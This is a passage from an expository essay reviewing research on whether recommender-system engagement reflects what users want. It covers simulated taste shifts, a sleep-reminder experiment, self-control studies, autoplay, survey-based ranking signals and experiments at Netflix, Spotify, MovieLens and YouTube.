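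In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used simulated users to measure how far such a system might shift people's tastes. These tastes can be pictured as positions on a dial, with all users starting near the same position. At some positions users chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. Users also gradually adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers trained one system to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it across all steps. They then scored the chosen items twice, once by users' tastes at the time and once by their initial tastes.

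| System | Engagement, by tastes at the time | Value, by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The short-sighted system moved tastes in the same direction, though less far. In the last row, Carroll and colleagues changed the reward so that items also had to suit both the user's original tastes and the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations. This reduced engagement somewhat and kept users' tastes much closer to where they began. The new reward still worked when the researchers inferred tastes from clicks instead of reading them from the simulation.

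A penalty like this also has a drawback for users. Someone who discovers through her feed that she loves motorcycle repair has moved away from her original tastes, and a strict penalty would count that against the system. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will sometimes flag harmless changes. They also say that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and that not every real setting does. In 2022, they wrote that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence of this sort occurs in practice.

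No one has shown user tampering, or the gains from it, outside a simulation. X's ranking model, which scores each post separately, is short-sighted in Carroll and colleagues' sense. But testing ranking weights by how often people come back rewards long-term effects, even if the model isn't built to optimise for them. If one set of weights happened to make users' habits more regular, it could be chosen without anyone knowing why it did better.

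### Users who ration their viewing

The simulated users in these models choose among the items on offer, but they do not respond to changes in their own opinions by watching less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, two engineers at the University of California, San Diego, have modelled users who do.

In the first version, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, represent an opinion as a number from −1 to 1. If a user clicks on a recommendation $u$, her next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion $x_0$, her latest opinion $x_{k-1}$ and the recommendation:

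$$x_k=\alpha x_0+\beta x_{k-1}+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,u$$

If she doesn't click, the recommendation drops out and her opinion moves back towards $x_0$.

Suppose a user starts firmly against a new law, at −1, and the platform keeps recommending articles firmly in favour, at +1. With $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.2$, she ends up at 0.25, mildly in favour, if she always clicks. If she steadily cuts her clicking to zero, she returns to −1, but has then stopped using the recommendations. She can also cut back only when her opinion has moved further than she is willing to accept. If she accepts a shift of at most 0.5, her opinion settles somewhere between −1 and −0.5, and she may be able to keep reading some of what the platform recommends.

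Mollabagher and Naghizadeh measure her welfare as the enjoyment she gets from what she clicks on, minus a penalty for how far her opinion has moved. Rationing gives her higher welfare when she puts enough weight on keeping her opinion, but always clicking can be better for her when she mostly wants to be entertained.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), by the same researchers, adds a social network, which makes rationing harder because recommendations can also influence a user through friends who still click on them. Rationing still limits the drift in her opinion better than clicking at a fixed rate. But if both the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her own, her chance of clicking shrinks towards zero, so she keeps her opinion only by giving up the content.

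The reply depends heavily on the assumption that opinions recover when people stop clicking. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, interest in an item changes only when the system shows it, so stopping would halt the drift without reversing it. The user must also remember her original opinion well enough to notice that it has changed. The proofs assume a platform that repeats one recommendation whatever she does. A real feed would learn from her refusals, as people who deliberately train their feeds hope. On an app that plays videos automatically, she has no click to withhold, so rationing would mean swiping away or closing the app.

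### A reminder to sleep that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms encouraged users to limit their viewing. It had 28 celebrities record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to go to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed what followed in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

The platform has more than 400 million daily users, who spend an average of about 1.8 hours a day on it. From 29 April to 6 May, it randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When someone in this group opened the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to the ranking scores of the sleep videos. The bonus stopped once one of these videos had appeared in that person's feed, so nobody received more than one boosted reminder. Everyone else formed the control group and had the normal ranking.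 Luo and colleagues studied 200,000 users, half from each group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. For someone who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, 2.18% is a little over two minutes a day. These averages include the large majority of the treatment group, who never received a reminder. For people who received one because of their assignment, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% and total use by 13.5%.

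The difference outlasted the campaign. The table shows their week-by-week estimates, which are slightly lower for the campaign week than the daily ones.

| Week | Total use | Late-night use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +2.1% | +13.8% |
| 1 week later | +0.9% | +6.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +0.9% | +5.0% |
| 8 weeks later | no clear effect | +3.6% |

The late-night effect is statistically strong in every week. The later effects on total use are weaker, and chance could plausibly explain them in some weeks.

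Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed a taste the system had under-served, much as our cook's system had under-served sport. The system had shown some users little celebrity entertainment, so it had collected little evidence that they liked it. When the campaign showed them a celebrity, they responded, and the system changed what it showed them afterwards. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration.

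Their model explains why ordinary use might never have corrected the mistake. Let $m$ be the share of celebrity content that the system estimates a user wants and $\theta$ the share she really wants. New data move the estimate a fraction $\omega$ of the way towards the truth, and the platform changes the feed only if the movement exceeds a threshold $\Delta$:

$$\omega\,|\theta-m|>\Delta$$

Suppose the system's estimate is 10%, the true value is 30% and the threshold is 5 percentage points. If everyday data are so thin that $\omega$ is 0.1, the estimate would move by only 2 points, which is below the threshold, so the feed doesn't change. If the campaign raises $\omega$ to 0.5, the estimate moves by 10 points and the feed shifts to 20% celebrity content, where it stays after the campaign ends.

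Several findings fit this account. The mix of recommended videos changed across many of the platform's 38 categories and stayed changed for eight weeks. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment generally gained the most, while books, cars and news declined. Users also watched a larger share of what the app recommended. Live-streaming, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, showed no effect.

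Simpler explanations fit the results less well. If people had merely enjoyed the novelty of a film star telling them to go to bed, the effect should have centred on the reminders and faded soon after they stopped. The same would be true if the videos had briefly drawn attention to the app or persuaded people that late-night viewing was fun. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because it would have made people repeat their old viewing patterns, not shift towards particular categories. That argument seems weaker if a new habit of staying up late could itself change what people watch. The ranking takes the time of day into account, so if games and anime are popular at night, later viewing alone might explain part of the change in what people watched.

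After the reminders, people became more willing to watch videos in almost all categories, with no clear link to how closely a category resembled celebrity content. This suggests that the reminders didn't simply advertise celebrity content, which should have raised willingness to watch celebrity videos and similar ones in particular. The videos may instead have made people feel warmer towards the platform as a whole. Luo and colleagues say they can't fully exclude this, although the flat figures for live-streaming count against it.

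Two of Luo and colleagues' results do not fit easily with a hidden taste for celebrities. First, celebrity entertainment rose only from about 2.03% to 2.04% of recommended videos in the weeks after the campaign, while games rose from about 3.9% to 4.1%. The effect on people who received a reminder would be several times larger, but the rise in games would still be much greater. Second, the researchers expected the biggest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system had the most left to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. The experiment shows that the campaign increased use and changed the feed. The researchers saw the system's recommendations but not its internal estimates, so they could only infer what it had learned.

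If Luo and colleagues are right, the loop corrected an error about what users liked, and the better match led them to use the app more, especially at the hours when the videos had told them to stop. Few people would expect this from the simulations. The reminder may have worked as intended on users who had not been up late in the week before the campaign. Among them, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, but the difference was only marginally significant. The researchers had no data on how long anyone slept, or on whether the people who stayed up were glad they had.

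## Does watching a video mean the user wanted it?

Suppose our cook was one of the people who saw a sleep reminder and then stayed up. Her log would show an unusually long session, and a system that ranks by viewing time would count it as a success. The log would look the same whether she agreed or woke up tired and wished she had closed the app at midnight.

Ranking by engagement depends on what economists call "revealed preference", the idea that people's choices show what they want. Defenders of this kind of ranking point out that feeds save people the work of searching and that people keep coming back. Critics think people often keep watching things they would not choose on reflection.

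### The case for trusting what people watch

Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (Lasser and Poechhacker, 2025). Somebody or something has to pick those few hundred. Letting a feed pick probably saves the largest share of a user's time when the content is short videos. If a video lasts 20 seconds and choosing one takes 10, a person who picks every video herself spends a third of her time choosing. She can also search only for things she has already thought of, and our cook wasn't thinking about lentils when the dal video appeared.

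People also use ranked feeds more than chronological ones. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people from platforms and research institutions. Several platforms had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. Those users spent much less time on the platform and returned less often. On Twitter, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Predicted engagement may not explain the whole difference, because the normal ranking also uses many other signals.

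Returning to an app is stronger evidence that users wanted the videos than continuing to watch, because opening the app tomorrow is a separate decision from watching one more video tonight. Someone who regretted every session would presumably come back less.

### One user, two decision-makers

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin their case against revealed preference with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may be right to conclude that the guest wants more, or the guest may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl.

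Their model puts two decision-makers inside each user. The impulsive one reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next item automatically. If not, the deliberate one decides whether to stay, taking into account what the rest of the session is likely to be worth. The deliberate one also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe the user's situation:

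- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item while she still wants more.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else she could do in the time an item takes.
- $q$, the "span", is the chance after each item that she still wants more.
- $p$, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item carries her on to the next one automatically.

A session then has two phases. At first she wants to be there, for an average of $1/(1-q)$ items, and each is worth $\bar v-W$ more to her than the alternative. Then she has had enough, but she stays for as long as each item carries her on to the next. This lasts for $p/(1-p)$ further items on average, and each costs her $W$. Her expected value $S$ and the expected number of items $T$ are

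$$E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $E[S]$ would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

Small changes in $p$, the chance of continuing automatically after each item, have large effects when $p$ is already high. If $p$ rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the average run doubles from 10 items to 20, even though the items are no better. The user wanted only the first item in each run, so the average number of unwanted items grows from 9 to 19.

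Suppose each item is worth 3 to our cook while she wants more, and her time is worth 1. The table shows an original feed and two ways of changing it.

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items watched | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 29 | 31 |

Both changes lengthen her sessions from 19 items to 29, but one leaves her with almost nothing while the other nearly triples what she gets. A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two changes apart.

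If the platform pushes $p$ in the second feed just above 0.952, her expected value drops below zero and she suddenly stops opening the app. Until then, the platform would see engagement climb steadily. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the level that produces the most viewing leaves the user with a value of exactly zero.

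Moreishness isn't always bad, though, because a gripping video may be both harder to leave and more enjoyable. Suppose an item's value rises from 3 to 4 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, with $q$ at 0.90. The cook then does best when $p$ is about 0.68, while viewing peaks when $p$ is about 0.97. A platform that removed all moreishness would make her slightly worse off.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the content that maximises engagement can differ from the content that maximises value in only two ways. It may be more moreish than the content that would serve the user best. Or it may hold her interest for longer while giving her less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short one would have done. The second can happen even to someone with perfect self-control. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes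 close to maximising value. They compare the bad case to junk food and the good case to salad.

Making people choose the next video protects them less than one might expect, because thumbnails can also appeal to impulse. If each of twelve thumbnails has a 10% chance of doing so, there is a 72% chance that at least one will. A platform that tests how many options to show, and keeps the number that produces the most viewing, will therefore often show too many. But Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case in which extra options leave the user better off and watching less.

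All this is theory, and its most debatable step is siding with the deliberate self. But researchers have tested two predictions that follow if impulses keep people watching: some users should want to restrict themselves in advance, and an interruption should shorten their sessions.

### People who pay to be stopped

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through adverts on Facebook and Instagram. An app on each participant's phone recorded the time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could use the app to set daily limits. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't immediately override it.

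Nobody paid participants to use the limits, but 78% of the group set ones strict enough to restrict their use. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six apps than the control group, a 16% reduction. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limit feature for another three weeks. Someone whose viewing already matched her wishes would have no reason to pay for it.

People in a separate treatment group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. During the three weeks of payments, their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less therefore seems to make it easier to keep using them less, as one would expect of a habit.

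Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that, without self-control problems, participants would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. This reduction is more than double the effect of the limits because, in the model, each day's excess use also strengthens the habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how habits fade. The surveys also helped participants set limits that matched their own stated ideal, so a limit button alone would probably reduce use by less. The study took place early in the pandemic, and its volunteers were not representative of Americans.

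*Digital addiction* (2026), a later policy brief by the same three economists, shows how widely participants varied around the average. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut that time by more than a fifth.

The brief also estimates that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. Estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. These figures are rough, but they suggest that people can watch far more than they would like and still be much better off with a platform than without it.

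It's unclear how much of the 31% is due to ranking, because the researchers measured all time on the six apps, including messages from friends and ordinary web browsing. They didn't include TikTok, and short-video feeds have grown a great deal since 2020.

### Turning off autoplay

By default, Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer does something. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 76 regular Netflix users in the United States to keep this feature on or turn it off for 10 to 17 days. Participants then requested their Netflix viewing records, which also covered the previous six months.

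Before the study, participants watched Netflix for about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. Daily viewing rose in both groups during the study, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, but it rose 21.0 minutes less in the group with autoplay turned off than in the control group. Turning autoplay off also shortened sessions by 17.6 minutes, relative to the control group and to each group's sessions before the study, and the gap between episodes grew by 24 seconds.

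In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, autoplay raises $p$ without changing the episodes. This fits well with one participant's comment that having to press a button three times made it obvious that this was the third episode. But Netflix's records include everything that played, whether or not anyone was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, so some of the 21 minutes may have been episodes playing to people who were already asleep.

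Although all the participants had autoplay on before the study, 62% said they didn't like content to play automatically. Afterwards, about half of those who had gone without autoplay planned to turn it back on, and about a third planned to leave it off. One wanted it back to avoid leaving a comfortable bed to find the remote. Schaffner and colleagues hadn't told them that autoplay lengthened their viewing, and knowing this might have changed some minds.

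Netflix's autoplay mostly continues a series that the viewer has already chosen. *WatchLens* (2026), a study on an experimental video platform, comes closer to measuring the effect of recommendation itself. The researchers kept the home feed, the stock of videos and the interface the same, and changed only how the system picked recommendations on the page where a video plays. Recommending similar videos lengthened sessions on all four measures, and total watch time changed most. But because all four measured how much people watched, they leave the same ambiguity as the table above: the similar videos may have suited people better or just been harder to leave.

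### What people say they want

Researchers can also ask users what they want to see. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who showed people tweets from their own engagement-ranked timelines and asked whether they wanted to see tweets of that type. Answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets. This is a modest gap, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 43rd if the answers followed a bell curve. People may well reply to a political tweet because it annoys them, and Twitter's formula gave replies a large weight, which could easily explain the gap.

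When YouGov asked Americans about whole feeds in a 2026 poll, 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones (*Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*). Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) takes the poll to suggest that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. They may, but a single poll can't show whether anyone's opinion of it changed. Some people may use social media more because they already like algorithmic feeds, and some who dislike the feeds may have stopped using it.

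Age probably matters too. Sky TG24 reports a strong link between age and a preference for chronological order. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. If the heaviest users are mostly young, age may explain part of the difference between heavy and light users.

### Ranking by other signals

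A platform that doubts whether watching a video means the user wanted it can add other signals to its ranking score. The most direct are survey answers about single items. Facebook has asked people whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube has asked what they thought of a video. Only a small random sample of users sees these surveys, so the company trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer and uses the predictions in ranking, much as it uses predicted likes. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already used surveys this way.

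The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers. As with likes, though, weak predictions can still improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook also trained a model on negative feedback, such as clicks on the small X in the corner of a post. Using that model in ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%.

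Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a way to use surveys that needs far fewer answers. A platform could ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but very moreish, and the platform should rely less on viewing time when ranking it.

Quality signals are scores that an item keeps no matter who is viewing it, such as a rating for clickbait or spam. Many people at the workshop had found that low-quality items tend to get more engagement. Ranking these items lower can reduce engagement at first but increase it later. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook did roughly the opposite, removing some quality terms from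 the ranking for a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and a test that short would have given a misleading result in both cases.

Another quality signal is whether a post gets good responses from people who usually disagree with each other. Ranking posts by this signal is called bridging-based ranking. Lasser and Poechhacker report early evidence that it increases consensus, but they also warn that it may bury controversial topics.

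Judging ranking by how often people come back, as companies already do, may also help. When YouTube switched from optimising for clicks to a mixture of clicks and watch time, clicks fell at first but retention improved in the long run. The two-decision-maker model supports this approach, because the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. A feed full of videos that people watch on impulse but don't value should therefore lead to long sessions by a shrinking number of users. It is hard to work out which ranking weights bring people back, because that takes many large, long experiments.

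Return visits may also be impulsive. More than 70% of Allcott and colleagues' participants said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up. Few of them can have first considered whether a session would be worthwhile. If use is partly habit, a platform that optimises for return visits will partly optimise for the strength of that habit.

Researchers disagree most about how these remedies would affect retention. Lasser and Poechhacker expect that feeds designed to serve society better may reduce engagement, which gives companies little reason to adopt them. Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom work at platforms, think quality signals and surveys can increase retention. For surveys, however, they rely on what platforms told them and know of no clear public evidence.

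Users may hardly notice changes to how their feed is ranked. In the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues collected, such changes usually shifted broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook's change to "meaningful social interactions" raised the share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. These results weaken both the claim that better ranking will make people happier and the claim that the present ranking makes them unhappy. However, the tests compare individuals, so they would miss effects on people who post or on a user's friends.

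### Items that people would have loved

Low viewing can also hide strong preferences. A click counts once, whether the user mildly liked an item or loved it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows mathematically the harm this can do, even when users have perfect self-control.

In one model, a platform offers two items at a time and the user takes one or neither. Everyone likes popular items moderately. A small fraction of users love niche items, and the rest find them disappointing. If that fraction is small enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing niche items, so the people who would love them never find them.

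Besbes and colleagues' alternative starts by offering one item of each kind and stops offering niche items if the user's choices suggest she isn't interested. For a platform that values the future almost as much as the present, this raised the total value to users by 53.4% and reduced engagement by 0.12%. A platform that cared only about the next choice would lose 10.6% of its engagement. The large gain depends on the assumption that a few users value niche items very highly. If 1% of users love the niche, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them in the model, compared with 1 for a popular item in the researchers' example. Few real videos can be that good, but the direction of the result is plausible, and the platform can use this method without asking users any questions.

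### When stated preferences mislead

Asking users also has problems. Their answers depend heavily on the wording. Platform staff at the workshop had often found that asking users whether a post angered them gave significantly different results from asking whether it would anger people in general. On five-point scales, most people choose four or five. "Worth your time" is such a low standard that it barely separates a decent post from an excellent one, and YouTube has used a scale with four positive options out of five, the highest being "absolutely outstanding".

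Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can also try different wordings of a survey question until an innocuous one justifies a decision that might otherwise be controversial. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Demoting posts that users rated badly may have been sensible, but if the former employees are right, the survey revealed little about what users wanted.

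When asked what they want, people may also describe the person they would like to be. Our cook might say that she wants more documentaries, then skip every one that arrives after a long day at work. Under the two-decision-maker model, her skipping counts as weakness by assumption. It is at least as reasonable to think that when she answered, she forgot how tired she would be. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves warn against simply minimising the time people regret, since a person who never opens the app has no regrets about it.

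In the YouGov poll, nearly half of Americans said they prefer chronological feeds, but research on Twitter in 2022 put the share of users who opted out of the algorithmic feed at between 1% and 10%. People tend to keep whatever setting they start with, so a low opt-out rate doesn't necessarily mean that the stated preference is insincere. An internal Meta document from 2021 found that only 0.72% of people hid the like counts on their posts when they had to turn hiding on, while 35% left the counts hidden when hiding was the default. An estimate of demand for hidden like counts based on behaviour alone would therefore depend heavily on which default Meta had chosen.

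## Do recommendations make people search and choose less?

Recommendations account for most of the viewing on several large video platforms. Chen and colleagues say that 90% of the videos people watch on Kuaishou come from algorithmic recommendations, but they give no source. The best-known figures for other platforms are older and come from the companies themselves. Epstein, Huang and colleagues cite two in *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* (2024). In 2015, Netflix employees attributed about 80% of hours streamed to its recommender system, and in 2018, YouTube's chief product officer said that people spent 70% of their viewing time on videos its system had recommended.

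*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Netflix employees, still applies the company's 2015 figure of 80% to the 97 billion hours people watched in the first half of 2026. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) cites an older figure of 60% for 2008. The 2008 figure counts choices while the 2015 one counts hours, and in 2008 Netflix was still mainly sending DVDs by post, so the rise from 60% to 80% doesn't necessarily mean that people gave up choosing for themselves.

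### Why a large share proves little

Much of the answer depends on what a company counts as a recommendation. Aridor, Chou and colleagues count any title on the Netflix homepage. Suppose our cook's colleagues have been talking about a series set in a restaurant. She opens Netflix to find it, sees it in the second row and presses play. She would have searched for it if it hadn't been there, but the log records the play as coming from a recommendation. On Kuaishou, where videos play without a click, one may start before she reaches the search box and be counted as a recommended view.

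Even a perfect count of the share of viewing that comes from recommendations wouldn't show whether people search less than they used to. Someone who once searched for ten videos a week and watched nothing else might now watch 100 a week, ten that she searches for and 90 that the app recommends. Recommendations would make up 90% of her viewing, though she searches as often as before. Someone who has cut her searches from fifty a week to ten could have the same 90%. To tell these two people apart, a researcher needs to know what each would have done without the recommendations.

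Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated something close to this for Netflix. They modelled how two million American subscribers chose among about 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025. In simplified form, the appeal of title $j$ to person $i$ on day $t$ is

$$u_{ijt}=a_{it}\cdot b_j+\beta_j R_{ijt}+\varepsilon_{ijt}$$

The first term measures how well the title fits her current tastes, which the model infers from what she has watched. $R_{ijt}$ is 1 if Netflix recommends the title to her that day and 0 otherwise, so $\beta_j$ is how much a recommendation adds to the title's appeal. The last term is random. She watches whichever title appeals to her most, or nothing if nothing appeals enough.

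The researchers then simulated worse recommendations. Engagement, meaning the chance that a subscriber watches something on a given day, fell by 16% with random recommendations, 12% with the most popular titles for everyone, and 4% with the method Netflix used ten years earlier. These figures don't translate directly into hours watched, but if 80% of viewing depended on good recommendations, random ones should have reduced engagement far more.

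Another of their calculations helps explain the gap. Someone who gets a Netflix recommendation for a title is much more likely to watch it than an average subscriber who doesn't. About 51% of that difference would exist without the recommendation, because the system picks people who already like that sort of thing. Another 42% arises because a recommendation has more effect on those people than on others. Only 7% is the effect of showing the title to an average subscriber. A company that credits its recommender with every play from the homepage is therefore including plays that would have happened anyway.

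Zielnicki and colleagues tested the model against an experiment that made some categories of title more prominent for randomly chosen groups of about a million people. The predicted changes in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of small changes to a homepage that works well. If the homepage stayed random for a year, people might go back to searching or reading reviews, but data from 35 ordinary days can't show how many would.

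### Do better recommendations replace searching?

Aridor, Chou and colleagues came closer to measuring displacement directly. From February to April 2025, Netflix randomly split 8.56 million subscribers into two groups. One kept the existing recommender, while the other got every improvement that engineers released over the next 60 days. The researchers recorded whether the first thing each person played in a session came from a recommendation, a search, a saved list or a programme they had already started.

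The improvements raised the share of first plays that came from recommendations by 0.5%, viewing hours by 0.37%, and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. So people relied on recommendations slightly more, but they didn't necessarily search less.

To see why, suppose that 60 of every 100 first plays originally came from recommendations. A 0.5% increase raises that share to 60.3%. The number of first plays per visit also rose by 0.47%, so the visits that once produced 100 plays now produce 100.47, with 60.6 from recommendations and 39.9 from other routes. Recommended plays rise by 0.6, while plays from other routes fall by only 0.1. If the starting share was 80%, plays from other routes fall by 0.3. In both cases, most of the growth in recommended plays is extra viewing. The other routes include continuing a half-finished series, so searches may have fallen by even less, or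 by more if people used another of these routes more often.

Sixty days is a short period of engineering, though. By the researchers' comparison, it raised the number of days on which people watched something by about a twentieth as much as ten years of better algorithms had at Netflix. A small displacement every two months could add up over time.

Spotify tested a much bigger difference in quality. For two weeks in spring 2019, it showed a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen to 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. The control group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their own sex, age group and country. The treatment group saw podcasts that a model chose for each person, based mainly on the music they listened to.

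Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%, but from a low base, with the average rising from about eight streams per 100 users to ten. Nearly all of the increase came from people who would otherwise not have tried a podcast. Streams that began outside the home screen, for example in search or the user's own library, rose by 10.5%. These should have fallen if personalised recommendations had replaced people's own searching.

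Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations affected what people looked for on their own. A more mundane explanation could account for at least part of it. The row of podcasts disappeared once someone had played one, so a listener who wanted another episode had to reach it some other way. She was choosing to return to the show, but she hardly had to search for it because Spotify had already recommended it.

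The experiment also measured variety, using Shannon entropy:

$$H=-\sum_c s_c\ln s_c$$

Here $s_c$ is the share of a person's streams that falls in category $c$. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who splits her listening evenly between comedy and true crime scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average score was 11.5% lower with personalised recommendations, and 3.3% lower for streams that began outside the home screen. Listeners also became about 6% more different from one another.

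The evidence on variety is weaker than the evidence on listening, because personalisation led more people to try podcasts, and newcomers who played only one episode would have narrow records. Holtz and colleagues made a separate estimate for people who would have listened under either set of recommendations, and variety fell for them too. Both groups in the experiment got recommendations throughout, so it can show the effect of personalising them but not what would happen without the row.

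Holtz and colleagues also describe an observational study of general listening on Spotify by Anderson and colleagues (2020). The music people chose for themselves was more varied than what the algorithms played them. Users whose listening became more varied over time did so by moving away from algorithmic listening. People with varied tastes were also less likely to leave Spotify and more likely to start paying for it. Recommendations may narrow what people hear, but it is equally possible that someone who develops an interest in jazz starts searching for it, which increases both the variety of her listening and the share she chooses herself.

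Recommendations can also prompt people to look things up. MovieLens is a non-commercial site that suggests films but doesn't show them. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, followed more than 1,000 MovieLens users for six months. They took the 750 films that the site rated most suitable for each user and split them at random into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It only asked for the user's opinion of films from the second, which drew attention to them without endorsing them. It did neither with the third.

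Users watched about 1.2% of the films the site neither asked about nor recommended, 1.4% of those it only asked about and 3.0% of those it could recommend. Recommending a film also raised the chance that a user would open its details page from 1.2% by 4.5 percentage points, while asking about it had no such effect. This suggests that many users checked a recommended film before deciding whether to watch it. That is a modest kind of seeking, since the site had already picked the film and the page was a click away. People who join a site to rate films are probably keener than most to read about them.

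### Choosing more partisan videos than YouTube recommends

Choosing can also mean ignoring the top suggestion. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate which political videos users chose from which ones YouTube recommended. They selected 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of a large American panel, deliberately including many from people who watched far-right channels.

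For each history, four bots with their own YouTube accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that the system had the same evidence about all four. Then they split up. One went on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations blindly: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random and one picked from the homepage at random. The researchers scored every video for partisanship by its channel and defined a user's preference as the gap between the human path and a recommended one:

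$$\text{preference}=y_{\text{user}}-y_{\text{recommended}}$$

Real users watched more partisan videos than bots that followed only YouTube's recommendations, and this held for all three kinds of recommendation. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels and small for people with centrist histories. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a moderate user's videos. After about 30 videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from their sidebar, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

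This is hard to reconcile with the idea that partisan viewers take whatever comes next, but it doesn't show how they found their videos. A person could have searched for them, followed links from another site or picked the angriest of thirty thumbnails in the sidebar, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues would count all of these as preference. Their data also didn't include phones. Someone at a desk who has to click on each video has more chances to choose than someone whose next video starts automatically.

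### What people do when the feed gets worse

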